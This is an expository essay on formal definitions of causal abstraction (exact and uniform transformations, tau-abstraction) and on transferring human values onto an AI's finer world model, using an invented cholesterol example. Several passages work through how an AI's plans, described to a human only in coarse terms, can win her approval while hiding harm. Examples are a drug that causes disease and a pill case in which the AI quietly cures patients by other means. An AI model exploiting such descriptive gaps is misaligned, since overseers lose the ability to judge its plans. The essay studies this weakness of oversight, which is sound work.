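# Formal definitions of causal abstraction and the transfer of human values to an AI's world model

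## Two causal models of one world, and values defined on the coarser one

Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. To predict what heating will do to a litre of gas, an engineer works with temperature and pressure instead of following each of its roughly 10²² particles. A political scientist may likewise explain an election by the behaviour of groups of voters, although individuals cast the votes. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) formally defines when two such descriptions count as causal models of the same system, and other researchers have since proposed stricter and looser definitions.

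The question also matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. People describe what they want in coarse terms, such as health, a fair trial, or enough money to retire on. An AI that plans well may use a much finer model, with many variables that humans have no words for. Someone then has to work out what people's wants imply about states that only the AI's variables describe. This looks manageable if the human's model is a correct summary of the AI's, but "correct summary" has several competing definitions, which support different conclusions. No published work seems to compare them for this purpose, so the link between the definitions and human values has to be argued from the definitions themselves.

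### What a causal model contains

A structural causal model has two kinds of variables. Endogenous variables are the ones the model explains, and each has an equation that computes its value from other variables. Exogenous variables stand for outside factors and have no equations. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, call a complete setting of the exogenous variables a *context*. If the equations contain no cycles, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables.

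Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. Outside factors E₁ and E₂ determine whether the first and second bulbs are on, and E₃ determines whether light comes through the window. The room is lit if at least one of the three factors is 1. Each factor is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, so there are eight equally likely contexts, and the room is lit in seven.

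An *intervention*, written X←x, replaces the equations for one or more endogenous variables X with chosen constants x and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, removing both bulbs leaves the room lit only in the four contexts with light at the window, so the probability of light falls from 7/8 to 1/2.

The equations are deterministic, so all the probabilities come from a distribution over contexts, which the equations turn into a distribution over states of the system. Each intervention changes the equations and so produces its own distribution over states. Rubenstein and colleagues use this to distinguish a causal model from an ordinary statistical model, which implies only one joint distribution once its parameters are fixed.

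Both papers also give each model a list of *allowed interventions*. In the light-bulb example, the list contains only the removal of bulbs, because the experimenter cannot reach the switch and the window has no curtains. Beckers and Halpern loosely describe the list as the interventions someone cares about for some reason, perhaps because she can perform them. A good deal of the disagreement between definitions of abstraction depends on who chooses the list.

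*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) assumes that the outside factors are independent of one another. Rubenstein and colleagues do not require this, and neither do Beckers and Halpern. The looser convention is useful here because the example below needs one outside factor to influence two variables at once.

An interventional question is about what will happen if someone acts. For example, how likely is light if someone takes out both bulbs? The answer was 1/2. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, given what actually occurred. It can involve the same intervention: if the room is lit this evening, how likely is it that it would have been lit had someone taken out both bulbs beforehand? Because the room is lit, we can exclude the one context in which all three factors are 0. Four of the remaining seven contexts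 have light at the window, so the answer is 4/7.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, arrange such questions in three increasingly rich layers: observational, interventional and counterfactual. They calculate a counterfactual probability by summing the probabilities of all contexts in which each stated outcome holds under its own intervention. They also cite the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which says that answers at a lower layer do not in general settle questions at a higher one without further assumptions. For example, two models can predict the same results for every experiment but differ on what would have happened to a particular patient had the treatment been different.

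### The state map and value transfer

The fine model is the detailed one, here the AI's, and the coarse model is the summary, here the human's. A *state map*, written τ (tau), assigns a state of the coarse model to each complete state of the fine model. For the gas, τ takes a full list of particle motions and returns a temperature and a pressure. The probability of a coarse state is the total probability of the fine states that τ maps to it.

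Suppose the human's utility function U assigns a number to each coarse state. *Value transfer* gives a fine state v the score U(τ(v)), where τ is the state map. To score an action, the AI computes the fine state that results in each context and averages the scores of these states over contexts.

An AI with a finer model needs something like this composition because U is defined on the coarse states and assigns no value to the fine ones. De Blanc's 2011 paper on what he called ontological crises used the same composition for an agent that replaces its own model. *Ontology identification*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of an agent whose programmers know atomic physics but no nuclear physics. They want it to make diamonds, so they write a goal that counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, where "carbon atom" is a basic kind of object in the agent's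 model. The real universe has nuclei with six protons instead of indivisible carbon atoms, so nothing in it matches the goal's definition. A person would simply reinterpret "carbon", but the agent needs a rule for doing so, and the article reports that nobody had one.

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* against trying to avoid the problem by aiming the AI at what the human observes, which does not change when the model does. In his example, an AI shows someone pictures from two possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one of them, a genocide is quietly under way in an obscure country. The pictures probably do not reveal it, so she ranks the worlds about equally, although she would much prefer the one without the genocide. She cares about a variable in her model of the world, and her observations are only evidence about it.

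Recent work on overseeing AI systems has the same two-step structure. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines the human's ontology as a function that maps a whole course of events to a list of numbers, each giving the extent to which one feature the human recognises is present. The value of the course of events is the sum of these numbers, weighted by how much the human likes or dislikes each feature. The paper treats the features as idealised, in that the human may be unable to compute them herself.

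However, any function from fine states to coarse ones can be composed with the values to score every fine state, so a bad state map produces bad scores without any warning. The choice of map can also settle moral questions. If the coarse model contains "persons" and the fine one contains brain regions and cognitive abilities, the state map has to classify chimpanzees somehow, and *ontology identification* points out that anyone who redefines "person" in terms of such parts has implicitly decided how much chimpanzees matter.

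### Total cholesterol and ambiguous manipulations

The standard example of a coarse model that goes wrong uses total blood cholesterol, which researchers once regarded as an important variable for the risk of heart disease. They assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. As Rubenstein and colleagues recount, higher total cholesterol went with more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. The total includes both low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it, so a diet that raises either one raises the total.

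Theories of causation usually assume that when someone sets exactly one variable, how she sets it makes no difference. Spirtes and Scheines (2004) point out in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* that this assumption fails for a variable that is a function of others. Setting total cholesterol, for example, is an *ambiguous manipulation* if its value doesn't determine the values of LDL and HDL.

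In Spirtes and Scheines's example, LDL and HDL cholesterol are each Low or High, and total cholesterol is Medium when exactly one of them is High. The chance of heart disease is 0.8 with high LDL and low HDL, and 0.1 with low LDL and high HDL, so the effect of setting total cholesterol to Medium depends on which one is High. Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to describe this effect. One can report the whole range of effects, put prior probabilities on the underlying variables, or answer "can't tell". One can also report a single figure as if it were the effect, which they call misleading. A randomised trial of total cholesterol produces this kind of answer, and its results don't show that the figure depends on how the experimenters changed the total. Passive observation doesn't reveal the effect either. By arithmetic from their table, about 61 per cent of people with Medium total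 cholesterol in the population they describe have heart disease, a rate that neither way of setting it to Medium would produce.

Setting a coarse variable can have a definite effect on one outcome but not on another. Spirtes and Scheines change the table so that both mixtures give a 0.3 chance of heart disease. Setting the total to Medium now has a definite effect on heart disease, but still no definite effect on a further illness that depends on HDL alone. So whether "total cholesterol" is a safe variable for defining a person's values depends on what else that person cares about. Spirtes and Scheines also note that the effect on heart disease is definite only for special values of the probabilities, and that the causal graph does not guarantee it.

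The case has remained difficult in later papers. Xia and Bareinboim's earlier *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) lets LDL and HDL each be 0 or 1 and defines the total as their sum, which is very nearly the setup used below. There too, the two ways of reaching a total of 1 have different effects. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) considers adding total cholesterol to the model as a variable in its own right. Setting the total to a new value while the equations for its components stay in place produces a contradiction, so at least one component can no longer follow its equation, and the instruction "raise the total" does not specify which. (That paper also counts a third component, very low-density lipoprotein, so a two-part sum is a simplification.) *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) works through a version with continuous quantities in which, for the interventions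 it considers, neither an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease nor the reverse arrow gives a valid model.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that, as with cholesterol, the effect of changing a coarse variable in everyday causal talk often depends heavily on how someone makes the change. In its toy model, X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. If we average the two X's and the two Y's, raising average X through X₁ changes average Y, but raising it through X₂ does not.

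### An example with numbers

A cut-down cholesterol case can carry the rest of the argument. The numbers are invented and have no medical standing.

In the fine model, A is a diet, 0 or 1. L stands for LDL and H for HDL, each 0 or 1. The outside factors are whatever determines a person's diet when nobody assigns one, and the person's constitution, which fixes how L and H would turn out on each diet. Disease, D, equals 1 exactly when L=1 and H=0. The two diets give these probabilities:

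| Diet | L=0, H=0 | L=0, H=1 | L=1, H=0 | L=1, H=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A←0 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A←1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |

The coarse model has only A, D and the total T = L + H. T is 1 with probability 0.2 on diet 0 and 0.5 on diet 1, and is otherwise 0. Disease depends only on T and chance. When T = 1, D is 1 with probability 0.1, and for any other value of T, D is 0. The state map keeps A and D and replaces L and H with their sum.

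The coarse model is exactly right for both diets. On diet 0, both models give a probability of 0.18 to T=1 without disease and 0.02 to T=1 with disease. On diet 1, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05. A trial that assigns these diets therefore cannot provide evidence against the coarse model, however many people take part.

Suppose the human thinks it good to have some cholesterol and very bad to have the disease. Her utility is 1 if T is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, with 5 subtracted if D=1. By her own model, T=1 brings a sure gain of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 5, so its expected value is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The expected value of T=0 is 0. She should therefore want T to be 1, and she should prefer diet 1, with an expected value of 0.25, to diet 0, with an expected value of 0.1.

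Suppose the AI can assign diets and also give two drugs, one that sets L to 0 and H to 1 and another that sets L to 1 and H to 0. In the table below, the third column is the value the human's coarse model assigns, on the natural reading that either drug just sets T to 1. The last column is the average of U(τ(v)) over the outcomes that the fine model predicts.

| Option | Chance of disease, fine model | Expected value, coarse model | Expected value, fine model |
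|---|---|---|---|
| Diet: A←0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Diet: A←1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Drug: L←0, H←1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drug: L←1, H←0 | 1 | 0.5 | −4 |

An AI guided by the 0.5 would prefer either drug to either diet and would be indifferent between the drugs, although one drug is the best option on the list and the other makes everyone ill.

The 0.5 is an average in which harmless cases, worth 1, outnumber harmful cases, worth −4, by nine to one. It holds as long as T=1 comes about in that proportion, which both diets happen to preserve (18 to 2, and 45 to 5). If the harmful share rises to a fifth, T=1 is worth nothing to her, and beyond a fifth she would be better off with T=0. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) handles this dependence by requiring the modeller to specify how people will carry out each coarse intervention in the fine model. If doctors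 only ever change total cholesterol by prescribing diets with comparable effects on LDL and HDL, replacing the two with their total loses less accuracy than if doctors can prescribe any diet.

The proportion can also shift when nobody intervenes directly on the finer variables. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) give an insurance example in which two plans both count as "cheap", but claims succeed nine times in ten under one and one time in ten under the other. One company mostly sells the first plan and its rival mostly sells the second. From their figures, a customer with a cheap plan has her claim approved 74 per cent of the time at the first company and 26 per cent at the second. A coarse model in which approval depends only on whether the plan is cheap makes wrong predictions once customers change company. The same problem would arise in the cholesterol example if one of the diets favoured LDL.

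The last column of the table, which used value transfer, was entirely correct. This suggests that the AI should compute outcomes in its own fine model, all the way down to disease, apply U(τ(v)) to the result, and ignore the coarse model's predictions. Where that is possible, it is the right thing to do, and the 0.5 is not used. It requires that τ pick out everything the human cares about, that the AI be able to follow each plan through to the outcomes that matter, and that the human's utility function be defined over those outcomes and specified separately from her beliefs about what leads to what.

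The last requirement is the doubtful one. A person asked what she wants may well answer "T at 1", because T at 1 is good in her model, and her answer already assumes the 0.5. An AI that learns from such answers, or from her approval of plans she can read only in coarse terms, acquires her causal beliefs along with her values. Given the proposal "set T to 1", she will approve it on the basis of the 0.5, whichever drug the AI intends to use. This is an inference from the example, and no study of actual oversight has tested it, but it assumes only that people sometimes judge means as well as ends.

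The figures for the two diets determine every answer about what assigning a diet would do, but the example deliberately leaves open what would have happened to a particular person on the other diet. Consider the people who fall ill on diet 0. Perhaps all of them would also fall ill on diet 1, or perhaps none would and diet 1 harms other people. The table is compatible with both cases and anything in between, because they differ only in how constitutions are distributed across the population. If the human's values include not harming people who would otherwise have been well, agreement on interventions will not be enough to transfer those values.

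How must the fine and coarse models be related for that 0.5 to be a sound guide to the AI's choices? They agree completely about the diets but disagree badly about the drugs, which suggests that any answer must first specify the interventions on which they have to agree, and Rubenstein and colleagues start by specifying these.

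## Exact transformations: matching outcome distributions for a chosen set of interventions

Rubenstein and colleagues start from a fine model, a list of allowed interventions on it, and a probability distribution over its contexts. Roughly, a coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine one if it gives the right probabilities for coarse outcomes after every intervention on the list. The definition uses the state map τ and a second function, the *intervention map* ω (omega), which pairs each allowed intervention on the fine model with one on the coarse model.

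### The definition

Write Fine(i) for the distribution over fine states after intervention i, and Coarse(k) for the distribution over coarse states after intervention k. The coarse model is an exact transformation if

τ(Fine(i)) = Coarse(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i on the fine model.

Here τ(Fine(i)) is the distribution over coarse states that results from applying τ to the fine outcomes.

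Beckers and Halpern describe the equation as two ways to reach the same result. One can intervene in the fine model and then summarise the outcomes with τ, or translate the intervention with ω and carry it out in the coarse model. For a heated gas, the first way is to work out how heat changes the motion of every particle and then compute the temperature and pressure. The second, shorter way is to treat heating as an intervention on temperature and use the coarse model to find the pressure. If the transformation is exact, both ways give the same distribution over temperature and pressure, so the coarse model is enough to predict the effect of heating.

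The intervention map must be onto, meaning that every allowed intervention on the coarse model has at least one counterpart in the fine model. So if people can physically carry out the fine interventions, they can carry out the coarse ones too. The map must also preserve the order of interventions. Intervention i comes before j if j makes all of i's settings and perhaps some more, so that someone can do i and then j without undoing anything. For example, removing one light bulb comes before removing both.

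Rubenstein and colleagues regard the order condition as one of their core ideas, and they give an example of what goes wrong without it. In the fine model, X₂ = −X₁, and a third quantity depends on their sum. Their coarse model keeps only the sum and the third quantity. Without intervention, the sum is always 0, as though someone were holding it there. If someone sets X₂ to 0, the sum varies with X₁, as though nobody were intervening. All the distributions match, but doing nothing in the fine model corresponds to holding the sum at 0 in the coarse model, and setting X₂ to 0 corresponds to doing nothing.

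Requiring that doing nothing corresponds to doing nothing isn't enough. In the paper's next example, setting X₂ to 0 corresponds to setting the sum to 1, and setting both X₁ and X₂ to 0 corresponds to setting the sum to 0. In the fine model, one can set X₂ to 0 and then also set X₁ to 0, but the corresponding interventions in the coarse model contradict each other because they set the sum to different values.

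### Three uses

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that three common ways of simplifying a model are exact transformations. They also prove that applying one exact transformation after another gives an exact transformation, so a modeller can combine these simplifications.

A modeller can drop any variable that influences nothing else in the model. If the equations contain no cycles, she can also drop any variable that no allowed intervention acts on, by substituting its equation into the equations of the variables it influences. For example, if the only allowed interventions assign diets, she can drop L and H and keep diet and disease.

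**Averaging.** Suppose there are n small causes W₁, …, Wₙ and m small effects Z₁, …, Zₘ, with

Zᵢ = cᵢ₁W₁ + … + cᵢₙWₙ + Fᵢ,

where the c's are fixed numbers and Fᵢ is an outside factor. The coarse model has only the two averages, W̄ and Z̄. The allowed interventions set all the W's, all the Z's, all of both, or nothing. The transformation is exact if the coefficients of each Wⱼ, added up over all the effects, come to the same number s for every j. In that case one unit of any cause adds s to the total of the effects, and it doesn't matter which cause supplied the unit. Adding up the equations and dividing by m gives

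Z̄ = (s·n/m)·W̄ + F̄.

(The theorem as Rubenstein and colleagues print it lacks the factor n, which Beckers and Halpern include.)

For instance, let Z₁ = W₁ + 2W₂ and Z₂ = 2W₁ + W₂, ignoring the outside factors. Setting W₁ to 4 and W₂ to 0 gives Z₁ = 4 and Z₂ = 8, while setting W₁ to 0 and W₂ to 4 gives Z₁ = 8 and Z₂ = 4. The average effect is 6 both times, which is three times the average cause of 2.

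Total cholesterol fails this condition. In a linear version where each unit of LDL adds one to the risk of disease and each unit of HDL subtracts one, the two sums are 1 and −1, so adding a unit of total cholesterol raises or lowers the risk depending on which kind is added.

An exact transformation can map a process to its equilibrium. The fine model follows several variables through time. Each variable's next value is a weighted sum of all the current values plus an outside factor that stays constant, and the weights make every run converge to a limit. The state map sends a whole history to its limit, and the allowed interventions hold chosen variables fixed at all times. If a single variable's next value is half its current value plus E, the limit is 2E. When several variables influence one another, the equilibrium model can contain cycles, in which X depends on Y and Y on X, although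 the process in time has none. Rubenstein and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of causal models with cycles. But the state map discards everything except the limit, including changes that can matter to someone. A food price that doubles for a year and then recovers has the same limit as one that never moved, so value transfer gives both histories the same score.

In all three cases exactness depends on which interventions are allowed, and according to the paper the transformations would stop being exact if the sets of interventions were larger. In the averaging case, setting W₁ alone leaves the average free to vary with the other causes, so it doesn't correspond to setting W̄ to any value.

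### The case for asking no more than this

An experimenter can estimate everything in the equation. She carries out each allowed intervention on enough randomly chosen cases and compares the frequencies of the coarse outcomes with the coarse model's predictions. Checking a definition that compared the two models context by context would require knowing how the same person would have fared on each diet, which no trial can observe.

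The equation compares only probabilities, so it also applies when the underlying laws are probabilistic. Judea Pearl holds that adding unobserved variables can always make a probabilistic causal model deterministic. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that in some quite simple settings no realistic variables can do this. If he is right, a definition of abstraction that requires an equation for every context will sometimes require equations that describe nothing real. He suggests that his result could be used to generalise causal abstraction, but leaves the details to future work.

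The modeller also decides which interventions matter. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with 99 voters in three groups of 33, whom a campaign can try to sway with either or both of two advertisements. Members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The coarse model, which keeps each group's vote total and the winner, is an exact transformation if the chosen interventions are only those on the advertisements. The intervention "make voter 3 vote yes" has no clear counterpart in the coarse model, which has no voter 3, but a campaign that can only buy advertisements doesn't need it.

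Exactness also has a consequence for value transfer that Rubenstein and colleagues don't draw, since they don't discuss values. For any utility function U on coarse states, averaging over both sides of the equation gives the expected value of U(τ(v)) in the fine model on the left and the expected value of U in the coarse model on the right. So for every intervention on the list, the human's model and the AI's model give the same expected utility, whatever she cares about, as long as her values are defined on coarse states.

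Because the two cholesterol models give the same outcome probabilities on each diet, they satisfy the definition if the list of interventions contains only the two diets and ω maps each diet to itself. For the same reason, they agreed on what each diet is worth. "Do nothing" can be added to the list if people's choice of diet is independent of their constitution. Rubenstein and colleagues treat total cholesterol as an invalid transformation, but their diets raise either LDL or HDL, whereas the invented diets happen to raise both in the same proportion.

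The list can't contain T←1. The intervention map is onto, so some diet would have to correspond to T←1, and neither diet makes T equal to 1 for certain. Exactness guarantees that among people on either diet whose total is 1, a tenth are ill, but not that *setting* the total to 1 would make a tenth of people ill. The human's 0.5 for "set T to 1" relies on the stronger claim about setting the total, so an exact transformation gives her no reason to trust it.

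Suppose the AI now adds its two drugs to the list. If ω pairs both drugs with T←1, exactness fails, because the coarse model predicts disease in one case in ten, while the harmful drug always causes it and the good drug never does. But the definition also allows ω to pair the harmful drug with "set T to 1 and D to 1" and the good drug with "set T to 1 and D to 0". The distributions then match, so the transformation is exact again, and the coarse model gives the correct values of −4 and 1. This works for the human only if the AI tells her that the harmful drug makes people ill, and not merely that it sets total cholesterol to 1. The guarantee therefore covers the AI's plans only under the descriptions that ω assigns to them.

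### Two unrelated models

Beckers and Halpern object that the definition is far too permissive. Any two deterministic models can be exact transformations of each other, even if they are as unrelated as a model of a person's cholesterol and a model of a thermostat. Suppose each list contains only the empty intervention, which does nothing, and probability 1 is on a single context in each model, so each system is certain to be in one state. If τ maps every state of the person to the thermostat's actual state, the equation holds because both sides put probability 1 on that state. The same construction works in the other direction.

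The problem, they argue, is that the coarse model can be arbitrary in any context that leads only to states with probability zero under every allowed intervention. If few interventions are allowed, or few contexts have positive probability, the coarse model is almost unconstrained.

A longer list of interventions would not always expose such a pairing, though a defender might reply that nobody would propose it. Suppose the lists contain the two diets and two settings of the thermostat's dial, and the contexts are still certain. The person ends up in one state on diet 0 and in another on diet 1. If τ maps these states to "dial low, room cold" and "dial high, room warm", the models again match exactly, and value transfer would recommend diet 1 to anyone who likes a warm room. Beckers and Halpern do not discuss this variation, but it follows from the definition, which allows τ to be any function.

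Randomness makes such accidents much less likely. Each diet produces three outcomes with its own probabilities, and it would be a strange coincidence if these could be added up to match the probabilities of a thermostat's outcomes under both settings. So the objection is most serious when an AI can predict nearly everything, or when the people checking it have tried very few interventions. In those conditions, exactness is weak evidence that the coarse model is about the same thing as the fine one.

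### What the authors left open, and later restatements

Rubenstein and colleagues give no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. In the cholesterol model nothing depends on disease, so a modeller may drop it. Nothing then depends on L or H, so she may drop those too, leaving a model that contains only diet. This model is an exact transformation of the original, but a person whose values were defined on it could not prefer health to disease. Transferring values therefore requires some reason besides exactness to think that the coarse variables include what the person cares about.

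They also leave open a softened version that accepts small errors in exchange for a simpler model, and they do not discuss counterfactuals, on which two models can disagree even when they agree on interventions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* adds that this definition and its early successors only help check whether a coarse model qualifies once both models are known. They do not help find a coarse model from limited data.

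Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, defend the general approach using *causal spaces* instead of models built from equations. A causal space consists of a probability distribution over states and, for each set of variables, a rule that gives the distribution after someone sets those variables to any given values. To relate two causal spaces, the modeller assigns fine variables to coarse ones and supplies a state map, which may be random. Setting all the fine variables assigned to a coarse variable and then applying the map must give the same distribution as applying the map first and then setting the coarse variable. This must hold for every setting, however improbable. The paper concludes that the objection about unrelated models does not apply to its framework, since no choice of probabilities can hide a disagreement about interventions.

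The reply is correct, but it defends a different definition, because the modeller no longer chooses the list of interventions. The two drugs both give a total of 1 but have opposite effects on disease, so with τ as the state map, no causal space containing T qualifies, even if people only ever assign diets. Buchholz and colleagues call the condition quite restrictive, but they also prove that if the state map is onto and deterministic, at most one coarse causal space fits a given fine one, so no part of the coarse model is arbitrary.

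*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) still uses the original definition as the standard for a faithful summary. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) finds it insufficient for studying learned representations, because agreement between two models under matching interventions does not show where in the fine model each coarse variable is located. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) restate the definition in category theory and observe that there is no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. They also distinguish maps that take specific fine interventions to coarse ones, as ω does, from maps that take coarse questions to fine ones, which they consider more fundamental. An AI needs the first kind of map to describe its plans to a person. It needs the second kind to carry out an instruction such as "lower my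 total cholesterol", since ω alone may leave several fine interventions to choose from.

Beckers and Halpern still let the modeller choose the set of interventions, but they require the outcome distributions to match for every probability distribution over the fine model's contexts.

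## Uniform transformations and tau-abstraction: letting the state map decide

Beckers and Halpern call a coarse model a *uniform transformation* of a fine one if, for every distribution over the fine model's contexts, some distribution over the coarse model's contexts makes the transformation exact. The coarse distribution can depend on the fine one, but both models' equations, the state map τ and the intervention map ω must stay the same.

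In the cholesterol example, the fine distribution gives the share of people with each constitution. If the human's model were a uniform transformation of the AI's, learning that some constitutions are more common than she had thought might require her to revise her probabilities, but never her equations.

### Agreement in every context

There are infinitely many distributions to check, but Beckers and Halpern prove that it is enough to look at single contexts. A coarse model is a uniform transformation exactly when there is a *context map* κ (kappa), which takes each fine context to a coarse one, such that

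τ(Fine(u, i)) = Coarse(κ(u), ω(i)) for every fine context u and every allowed intervention i.

Fine(u, i) is the single state that the fine model reaches in context u after intervention i, and Coarse is defined the same way for the coarse model.

A context map κ gives a uniform transformation because, for any distribution over fine contexts, we can move the probability of each context u to κ(u). Matched contexts lead to matching states, so the outcome distributions match too.

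The other direction uses a distribution that gives a single context u probability 1. The fine model is then certain to reach one particular state after intervention i. Exactness requires a coarse distribution that makes the corresponding coarse state certain after ω(i), so the coarse contexts that lead to any other state have total probability 0. The same coarse distribution has to work for every intervention on the list. If the list is finite or countable, the coarse contexts that lead to a wrong state under at least one intervention still have total probability 0, so at least one coarse context leads to the right state under all of them. The context map sends u to such a context.

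The argument can fail for uncountable lists. Suppose people can set a dial to any real number between 0 and 1. In the fine model, an alarm never sounds. In the coarse model, the alarm sounds if the dial exactly equals an outside factor V, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The alarm then has probability 0 of sounding at each setting, so the two models match for every fine distribution. But in each coarse context one setting triggers the alarm, so no context map exists. Beckers and Halpern assume a countable list when they prove that the context map exists, but they omit the assumption from the theorem that relies on it.

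Two of the earlier examples are uniform transformations. In the example with 99 voters, a context fixes how each voter responds to each combination of advertisements, and the context map records each group's total for each combination. This works even if members of a group respond with different probabilities. In the example with averages, the context map averages the outside factors.

Agreement in every context is much stronger for value transfer than agreement on average. For any utility function the human has on coarse states, her model and the AI's assign the same utility to each allowed intervention for each person, not just the same expected utility across a population. So if the AI learns a particular patient's constitution, the human's model is still a sound guide to treating that patient, as long as someone tells the human which coarse context applies. Beckers and Halpern don't discuss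 values, but this result follows directly from the equation.

### People whose cholesterol switches

The two cholesterol models fail this stronger test, although they are an exact transformation for the two diets. A person might have L=1 and H=0 on diet 0, but L=0 and H=1 on diet 1. Her total is 1 on both diets, but she is ill on diet 0 and well on diet 1. In the coarse model, disease depends only on T and chance, and a context fixes chance. T=1 therefore leads to disease on both diets or on neither within any one coarse context, so no coarse context matches this person.

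The same point holds for distributions. If everyone had this constitution, T would always be 1, everyone on diet 0 would be ill and everyone on diet 1 would be well. The human's model has a single probability of disease given T=1, and no value fits both diets. A coarse model in which diet also affected disease directly could fit, but hers has no such link.

The problem arises whether or not anyone actually has this constitution, because some distribution gives it probability 1 as long as the fine model includes it. If the fine model contained no constitutions in which cholesterol switches from one kind to the other, a context map would exist. It would record a person's total on each diet and whether her cholesterol is the harmful kind when her total is 1.

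The figures for the two diets are compatible with a population that has no switchers:

| Share of people | Diet 0 | Diet 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | LDL | LDL |
| 18% | HDL | HDL |
| 3% | neither | LDL |
| 27% | neither | HDL |
| 50% | neither | neither |

They are also compatible with a population that has some. No trial can tell these populations apart, so a trial can't establish that the human's model is a uniform transformation, though it can confirm that the model is exact for the diets. Whether the model is a uniform transformation depends on which constitutions the modeller thinks possible.

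### Where uniformity is still too weak

Beckers and Halpern introduced uniformity to exclude pairs like the person and the thermostat, and they write that neither of their two unrelated models is a uniform transformation of the other. This appears to be a mistake for the state map they chose, which sends every state of the first model to one fixed state of the second. Every distribution on the first model's contexts therefore produces that fixed state with certainty, and a suitable distribution on the second model's contexts always matches it. This makes the second model a uniform transformation of the first, although a condition they add later excludes the pair.

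They give two further examples to show that uniformity isn't enough. In one, two models have the same variables, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. In the copying model, X₂ always equals X₁. In the unconnected model, each variable has its own outside cause. The allowed interventions set X₁ alone in the copying model and set both variables to the same value in the unconnected model. Let τ leave every state as it is, and let ω pair "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", and likewise for 0. Both interventions in a pair give X₁ and X₂ the same chosen value, whatever the context, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

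Beckers and Halpern find this unacceptable because two different models shouldn't each be a higher-level description of the other. They concede that nothing is wrong if one considers only these interventions, but they argue that the two maps conflict. If τ leaves states unchanged, ω should leave interventions unchanged too. ω would then map "set X₁ to 1" to itself, and the models would disagree, because that intervention does nothing to X₂ in the unconnected model.

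Suppose X₁ is whether a patient takes a pill and X₂ is whether she recovers. The human believes that the pill cures people, and the AI knows that it does nothing. Whenever the AI gives the pill, it also cures the patient by other means, and ω maps the whole procedure to "gave the pill". The human's predictions always come true, and her model assigns the correct value to each of the AI's plans. But she learns nothing about the pill, and if she later gives it to someone herself, her model will mislead her. This application is an inference from the example and isn't in the paper.

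In the other example, the coarse model has all the fine model's variables plus one that influences all the others. When the extra variable is 1, the others behave as in the fine model, and when it is 0, they may behave in any way. If τ adds "the extra variable is 1" to every fine state, the result is a uniform transformation, because we can always choose a coarse distribution in which the extra variable is never 0. The coarse model is then more detailed than the fine model it is supposed to summarise.

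A human's model could contain such a variable. Suppose she believes in luck and thinks the world works normally as long as her luck holds. If she also values being lucky for its own sake, value transfer will score every state the AI could bring about as lucky, because τ maps them all to states in which her luck holds.

### The intervention map that tau induces

Beckers and Halpern handle the first example by computing the intervention map from τ. A complete state is compatible with an intervention if the variables the intervention sets have the values it assigns. For each intervention on the fine model, they apply τ to every compatible state. If the resulting coarse states are exactly those compatible with some coarse intervention, the induced map ω_τ takes the fine intervention to the coarse one. There is never more than one such coarse intervention, and if there is none, ω_τ is undefined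 for that fine intervention.

In the cholesterol example, the harmful drug is the intervention (L,H)←(1,0). It leaves A and D free, so four fine states are compatible with it, one for each combination of A and D values. T is 1 in all four, so they map to exactly the coarse states with T=1, and the drug's counterpart is T←1. The same method gives the other results below.

| Intervention on the fine model | Coarse states that τ returns | Counterpart |
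|---|---|---|
| A←0 | all with A=0 | A←0 |
| (L,H)←(1,0) | all with T=1 | T←1 |
| (L,H)←(0,1) | all with T=1 | T←1 |
| (L,H)←(1,1) | all with T=2 | T←2 |
| L←1 | all with T=1 or T=2 | none |

The calculation ignores the equations, so it includes the state with L=1, H=0 and D=0 even though the harmful drug always causes disease. The counterpart therefore reflects only what an intervention sets, and the coarse model has to produce the effects. This means the modeller can no longer restore exactness by pairing the harmful drug with "set T to 1 and D to 1".

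The order condition of Rubenstein and colleagues now holds automatically. Adding settings to an intervention leaves fewer compatible states, so τ maps them to no new coarse states, and the coarse counterpart keeps every setting it had before. If τ is onto, the empty intervention on the fine model also corresponds to the empty intervention on the coarse model.

### The three conditions

A coarse model with its list of allowed interventions is a *tau-abstraction* of a fine model with its own list if it meets these conditions:

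- τ is onto, so every coarse state corresponds to at least one fine state.
- There is a context map that is also onto and makes the two models agree in every context for every allowed intervention, with ω_τ as the intervention map.
- The allowed interventions on the coarse model are exactly the counterparts, under ω_τ, of the allowed interventions on the fine model.

The definition of tau-abstraction requires no probability distribution. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022), a review of the competing definitions, presents it as stronger than uniform transformation, and Beckers and Halpern prove that every tau-abstraction is a uniform transformation. A tau-abstraction of a tau-abstraction is also a tau-abstraction, and the same holds for uniform transformations.

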